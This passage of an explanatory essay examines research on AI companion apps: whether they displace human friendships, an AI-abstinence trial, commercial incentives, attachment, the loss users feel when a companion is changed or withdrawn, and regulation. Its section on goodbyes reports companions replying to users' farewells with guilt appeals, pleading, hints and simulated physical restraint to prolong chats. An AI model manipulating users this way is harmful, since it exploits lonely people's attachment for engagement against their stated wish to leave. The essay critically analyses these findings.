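A study in *Psychology & Marketing*, which also published the Durham paper, seems to offer stronger evidence of a trade-off. Shaphali Gupta, of the Indian Institute of Management Kozhikode, and her colleagues Sumit Saxena and Sonia Kataria studied emotional intelligence in chatbots, by which they mean a simulated ability to recognise and respond to feelings. *Emotionally intelligent AI chatbots improve mental health but destroy real-world social ties* (Petrova, 2026) describes three stages of research.

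Gupta's team first read posts about Replika on Reddit, YouTube and the review site Trustpilot. Many users felt better for having Replika, but some had drifted away from their friends. Petrova (2026), in *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections*, quotes one user who was "hardly left with any time to talk to my friends".

The researchers then asked 167 students to imagine feeling lonely and chatting with a digital friend. Half read about an empathetic chatbot and half about a more robotic one. Those who read about the empathetic chatbot expected better psychological well-being, which includes happiness and a sense of purpose, but worse social well-being, meaning their connection to friends, family and community. Both differences were associated with how close the students felt to the chatbot.

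In the second experiment, with 350 students, some imagined texting the chatbot. Others watched a video demonstration and imagined it sitting beside them through augmented reality, which places digital images in a view of the real room. When the chatbot was empathetic, augmented reality made students feel closer to it, expect to feel even better, and expect to be even less connected to other people.

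This design cannot support the word "destroy" in the first headline. Petrova notes that the students were responding to hypothetical scenarios, so the experiments did not measure any change in anyone's friendships. They are evidence of what students think an empathetic chatbot would do to them, and people often get such predictions wrong. In the experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, participants underestimated how much a 15-minute chat would help. A student who has just imagined confiding in a warm digital friend may also be inclined to say she would need her real friends less, whether or not she would act that way.

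Kirk and colleagues made a similar comparison using real conversations. People who talked to the warm versions of the AI did not show the decline that students imagined. Those conversations lasted only five to ten minutes a day, so heavier use might have a different effect.

The online posts are better evidence that displacement sometimes happens, since their writers were describing their own lives, but they can't show how often.

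### Two weeks without AI assistants

Zhao and colleagues tested for displacement in another way, by taking AI away from people who already used it, in a study of 625 ChatGPT users between May and July 2026. They reasoned that giving up AI should reduce contact with others if it had been saving people time that they then spent together, but increase contact if people had been asking AI for help instead of asking each other.

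A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses of AI services for 14 days in one group and one day in the other. During that time, it also checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device. Among those who completed the final survey, 81% of the 14-day group and 92% of the one-day group fully complied.

The results favour displacement. Compared with the one-day group, the 14-day group became less lonely (by 0.10 standard deviations), had more in-person interactions (0.18) and felt more socially supported (0.10). In short daily surveys, the gap between the groups in the number of people they interacted with grew over the two weeks. The gap in time spent socialising also grew, although the average difference wasn't significant. Participants didn't work significantly less, so the extra contact probably didn't replace work. Their emotional state and broader well-being did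 not change significantly.

When participants in the 14-day group described their social interactions in their own words, about 42% of answers reported better interactions, about as many reported little or no change, and 9% reported worse or mixed ones. Some participants had asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas, but only 8% of answers explicitly mentioned turning to people for help or interaction they would have sought from AI, while 9% mentioned having more free time or fewer distractions. Asking people instead of AI may therefore explain only part of the reported improvement.

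The researchers also tested whether changes in people's social lives after one week accounted for lower loneliness at the end. They found small indirect effects through time spent socialising (−0.025) and satisfaction with social interactions (−0.054). These analyses were exploratory and, as is usual with mediation analyses, can't rule out that people became less lonely for another reason and then enjoyed company more and sought it out.

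A more serious concern is that participants knew which group they were in. Someone who has agreed to spend two weeks without AI and reports daily how many people she has met can easily guess what the researchers expect. She might report more contact than she had, or make a point of calling a friend. The call would be real contact, but the experiment would have prompted it. The 14-day group could also earn $80 for complying, compared with $5.71 for the one-day group.

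Zhao and colleagues gave the control group a day without AI partly to reduce this problem, but one day is a much smaller commitment than two weeks. The lack of change in emotional state is more reassuring, because participants who wanted to please the researchers would probably have reported being happier as well as less lonely. Even so, a wish to please was most likely to affect answers about loneliness and social contact, because seeing more people is an obvious thing to report after two weeks without a phone assistant.

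The gap in loneliness was larger (0.16) two weeks after the abstinence ended, but the benefit may not have grown, because fewer people answered and the researchers used a different statistical model. It is also unclear why the benefit lasted. Participants in the 14-day group said they were still using AI less than the control group, but ChatGPT records shared by 326 people showed no significant difference. The 14-day group may have kept up the social habits they had formed, or knowing they had been through a detox may still have influenced their answers.

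The experiment bears only indirectly on companions. Most participants (84.4%) used AI most often for productivity, and a fifth had never used it for social purposes. When Marta asks ChatGPT how to fill in a leave form, she misses a short exchange with a colleague at the next desk, who is available and might go on to ask about her holiday. When she tells her AI companion about her day at eleven at night, there may be nobody else to tell. A companion could therefore displace less human contact than an assistant does, though it could also displace more, because the conversations it replaces are the kind that keep friendships going.

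### What a trial with companion users would add

A similar experiment with regular users of companion apps would address both gaps in this evidence. Researchers would randomly choose which participants gave up their companion, so the results wouldn't depend on whether lonely people chat more, as the Character.AI survey results do. Those participants would also be giving up company rather than help with work.

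Researchers would need to record how much time people spent with others before and during the trial. Phone logs would be a useful supplement to questionnaires because they are less easily biased by participants' expectations. The control group could give up something else that takes a similar amount of time, such as a favourite game or video app, so that both groups knew they were making a sacrifice and had an hour to fill. If only those who gave up their companion started seeing more of their friends, the most likely explanation would be that the companion had been displacing human contact. If both groups did, the companion would be no worse than other screen time. If those who gave up their companion became lonelier and saw no more of anyone, it had probably been filling time they would otherwise have spent alone.

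That last result would need careful interpretation, because people may miss a companion in the first few days and adjust later. Yuan and colleagues mention that many Replika users were distressed when the app abruptly removed its erotic role-play feature. A trial should therefore last well over two weeks. The researchers would have to look after anyone who relied on a companion to cope with suicidal thoughts, or might reasonably exclude them. The most attached users might also refuse to take part. Zhao and colleagues recruited only people who would give up AI for $40 a week, and someone who regards a companion as a partner may not accept any sum.

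Taking a companion away is also a poor way to test whether people learn social skills by practising with it. If Marta has learned from it how to invite a colleague to lunch, she will still know how after she deletes the app, and researchers will see no loss. To measure that benefit, they would have to give companions to people who have never used one and count how many invitations they make over the following months.

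## Can a commercial companion remain a temporary aid?

Bahar's team want companions to support users' well-being, include protections and remain a temporary complement to contact with other people. If Marta's companion did all that, she might no longer need it by the summer, and the company might lose her as a customer.

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) describes companion apps as having sessions as long as those of games, but customers who quit at a high rate. That gives companies a reason to hold on to people who might otherwise leave.

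### How companion companies make money

Companion apps earn money from subscriptions, advertising and purchases inside the app, and each creates a different incentive. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) lists Replika's prices as $19.99 a month, $69.96 a year or $299.99 for life. If Marta pays monthly, Replika's parent company, Luka, receives about $80 if she leaves after four months and about $480 if she stays for two years. If she buys a lifetime subscription, Luka has her money whether or not she opens the app again, and keeps slightly more of it if she doesn't, because each reply costs money to compute. An app that shows adverts earns more the longer she chats.

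Muldoon and Parke think these incentives conflict with what lonely people need. They call the result "cruel companionship", adapting the cultural theorist Lauren Berlant's idea of cruel optimism, in which people hold on to a hope that works against their interests. In their account, users become attached to software that can't meet their emotional needs and provide more revenue and data as they grow more dependent, so a company can profit from prolonging the loneliness it promises to relieve.

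This argument is based on incentives, not on measurements of what companions do. A company could also profit from loneliness that it neither causes nor prolongs. Muldoon and Parke accept that a company's interests partly align with its users', because people value a service that helps them.

The commercial case for treating users well is that people who feel better will stay and recommend the app. Replika gained most of its customers through word of mouth, according to De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, so by upsetting users it risked losing new ones. But this gives a company a reason to please its users, not to help them need it less, since Marta could be delighted with a companion that had replaced her friends.

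### What happens when a user says goodbye

A goodbye is a useful test of these incentives because the user has just signaled that she wants to stop. In the farewell study, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp first measured how often people say goodbye to a chatbot. People did so in 23% of 2,650 Cleverbot conversations and 11.5% of 20,810 conversations on Flourish, a well-being app. Longer conversations were more likely to include a goodbye.

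They then tested six popular companion apps. In each of 200 conversations per app, a language model played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion and said goodbye. Two of the researchers classified the companion's last reply. They counted it as manipulative if, for example, it made the user feel guilty, hinted at something she would miss or described physically stopping her from leaving.

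The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai, an average of 37.4%. Flourish produced no such replies. It is a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose, and sold no premium extras at the time. Because De Freitas has a stake in Flourish, it would be good for another team to repeat the comparison.

The overall rate depends on what counts as manipulation. The most common type, about a third of the total, was a reply suggesting that the user was leaving too soon, something friends often say out of politeness. Without that type, the average falls to about 25%. The remaining replies are harder to excuse, since they include pleas that the companion exists only for the user.

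The three apps with adverts replied manipulatively to 43% of goodbyes, compared with 29% for Replika and Character.AI. This is consistent with advertising rewarding longer chats, but Chai had adverts and the lowest rate of the five, and five apps are too few to be conclusive. The test also can't show whether anyone intended these replies. Developers may have written instructions for them, or the models may have learned them in training. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers talked to popular characters, some of which users may have written to be clingy.

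The researchers used their own chatbot, Jessie, to test whether such replies work. They had 1,161 adults talk to it for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Jessie replied with either a plain farewell or one of five manipulative messages, assigned at random. Participants could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges, imagined using the app and rated how likely they would be to quit it.

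| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds in the chat afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hint that there is one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demanding an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Suggesting it is too soon to leave | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Pleading that it needs the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

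All five manipulative replies kept people in the chat longer. The hint made people curious, while other replies made some people angry enough to argue. Enjoyment didn't explain the extra time. In 75% of the 250 continued conversations the researchers read, the participant repeated that they wanted to go. Many did so politely, and one told the chatbot to take care of itself too.

The last column matters most for the commercial argument. People said they would be more likely to quit an app if the companion grabbed or pleaded, so a company has a reason to remove those replies. The hint kept people longest and didn't make them significantly more likely to quit. The risk of losing customers may therefore lead companies to remove clumsy manipulation but not the most effective kind.

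The extra time was small, about 82 seconds after a 15-minute chat, and the participants had no history with Jessie. The experiments can't show whether such replies keep anyone using an app for months or make anyone lonelier, but they do show that time spent in an app is a poor measure of how much people want to use it.

### Why a good listener is hard to leave

A company could remove every trick and still have users who find it hard to stop using its companion. Attachment theory holds that upset people turn to someone they expect to be reliable and comforting, and are distressed if they lose that person. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* applies this theory to AI companions, which combine apparent empathy, validation and constant availability. If Marta feels calmer each time she opens the app after a bad shift, she has more reason to open it after the next one. A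 friend who is sometimes asleep or busy gives her a reason to get to know other people too.

The attentiveness that helps her feel heard can therefore also strengthen her attachment. That fits the trial by Kirk and colleagues, in which a warmer AI made people more eager to seek AI companionship.

Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira (2026), in *Tool or Companion?*, trace part of the problem to training that rewards replies people perceive as warm and empathic. If they are right, a model can encourage reliance even if no one intended it to. They recommend treating chatbots primarily as tools. That would disadvantage lonely users, because the companion in the three-chatbot experiment relieved loneliness far more than a formal assistant running on the same model.

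De Freitas distinguishes attachment, in which the user seeks comfort, from caregiving, in which the user feels responsible for the companion. Pleas such as "I need you" make leaving feel like abandoning someone in distress. He would keep availability, validation and empathy but remove simulated distress and guilt appeals. This division seems sensible but hasn't been tested much. He predicts that pleas will work better on people who are already attached. In the farewell study, the hint worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after 15, but the researchers didn't repeat that comparison with pleas, and ten more minutes is too little time to form a relationship.

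*Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies. The review found that people form meaningful bonds with robots and chatbots, but it did not find enough evidence of true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. The reviewers instead describe a wide spectrum of involvement. Losing a companion can still distress a user who doesn't meet the definition of attachment or addiction.

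### When the companion changes

In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data because of risks to minors. Luka then removed erotic role-play for users everywhere, without warning. Users whose companions had flirted with them the week before now got requests to change the subject.

Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, reports that De Freitas and his colleagues compared Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after this update. They did the same for OpenAI's August 2025 replacement of GPT-4o with the reportedly colder GPT-5, and analysed 54,861 posts in all. Negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forums and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT ones. Among posts expressing the loss of an attachment, about 20% on Replika and 15% on ChatGPT also mentioned mental health, with terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

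These percentages are shares of posts, so they don't show what share of users were upset. In the earlier working paper, the number of Replika posts per day roughly quadrupled after the update, so upset users may have posted more while contented ones stayed quiet. Reddit users are also likely to be unusually keen on the app. But the working paper found no similar rise in negative posts at the same time the year before, or after a different Replika update, so this change very probably did upset people.

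In a survey of 120 Replika users, respondents expected to mourn losing Replika (an average of 64 out of 100) less than losing a pet (75), but more than losing a favourite car, app or brand. They expected to be about as disappointed at losing an app or a car as at losing Replika. Luka's chief executive helped distribute the survey through the company's own forums, so it probably reached the most devoted users.

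A company can also run out of money. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts its debts at more than $50 million and reports that the company blamed high development costs. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the winning bidder for the app, brand and AI models, at over $32 million in cash and other consideration. Its chief executive, Colin Adams, said the platform would keep running under an owner committed to its safety standards.

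The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that the deal includes 21 million user accounts and faces resistance from state regulators before a court hearing in December. The price, which also covers the brand and the models, works out at about $1.50 per account. Someone who has confided in a Character.AI persona for two years has no say in who buys it or how the buyer changes it.

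### Safeguards and the evidence for them

The simplest safeguard is a plain goodbye from the companion. In the farewell experiment, which effectively tested this, people who received a plain goodbye left after 16 seconds on average. A developer could adopt it without making the companion less attentive during the conversation.

De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues tested a second safeguard, the option to restore the old companion after an update. They asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine that an update had either changed nothing or made their companion cold and uninterested. Among those who imagined a cold companion, mourning averaged 51 out of 100 without the option and 39 with it, which was still higher than the 16 among those who imagined no change. The option also slightly increased mourning when nothing had changed, perhaps because it made people suspect a hidden difference. Luka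 offered a similar option in March 2023, when it let users who had joined before February return to their original Replikas.

The Flourish trial provides some support for prompting users towards human contact, but the app did several other things too, so the trial can't isolate the effect of the prompts. A fair test would give two groups the same companion and add the prompts for only one.

Direct evidence on time limits is scarce. The closest is an experiment by Zhao and colleagues, but it tested giving up AI assistants completely, not limiting daily use of a companion. If a companion closed after 30 minutes, some users might go to bed, while others might switch to a rival app. The limit could also cut someone off during a crisis, so it would need exceptions.

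Reminders that the companion is an AI may do little to reduce attachment, because most users already know. They could also weaken the companion's benefit, since people in the experiment by Yin and colleagues felt less heard when the same reply carried an AI label. The case for reminders is stronger for children and for people who have started to lose track of what is real.

None of these measures gives the relationship an ending. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) lists the lack of a natural endpoint among the traits that could do harm, along with the risk that a company withdraws the product. Unlike a friend, who may move away or become busy, a companion can continue unchanged for as long as the user pays. In *"Death" of a Chatbot*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026) designed endings that give explicit closure, help users practise social skills and direct them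 towards other people. Their designs are illustrations, and no major platform had built a deliberate ending when they wrote.

A company could also sell a companion for a fixed period, as a language school sells a course. Marta might pay for three months of support after moving to Leeds and spend the last two weeks planning ways to meet people. The company would lose nothing if she then left, but it would have to keep finding new customers and compete with apps that let people stay.

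### What the law requires

California's Senate Bill 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires companion operators to disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person might think it was human. At least every three hours, operators must also remind users they know to be minors that the chatbot is an AI, and suggest a break. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires disclosure to users of any age at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours while it continues. Both states also require operators to have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts.

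Most conversations will end before a three-hour reminder appears. Even the Cleverbot users who mentioned loneliness chatted for only 34 minutes on average. Neither law, as passed, specifically regulates how a companion may respond to a goodbye.

China has gone further. Its interim rules on humanlike AI services, in force since 15 July 2026, forbid companies to flatter users excessively or induce emotional dependence in ways that damage users' real relationships. They also ban virtual partners and relatives for minors. Jiang Outong (2026) reports in *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* ("My AI lover vanished this summer") that at least two major platforms withdrew user-made humanlike companions on the day the rules took effect. Some users told Sixth Tone that they felt an "emotional void" (*China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners*, 2026).

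Cheng Yu, one of the people Jiang interviewed, runs a hotpot restaurant in Shandong and used to message her companion after finishing work at about one in the morning. She now rereads their old conversations until she falls asleep. Another interviewee, a graduate student, saw the notice on 3 July and tried to move her companion to a separate app, but she couldn't transfer any of her chats because another user had created the character.

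In both Italy and China, officials acted to protect users, and people who were already attached to a companion then suffered an abrupt loss. A rule against encouraging dependence could avoid some of that harm by requiring a long notice period and a way for all users to keep their conversations, even if someone else designed their companion.
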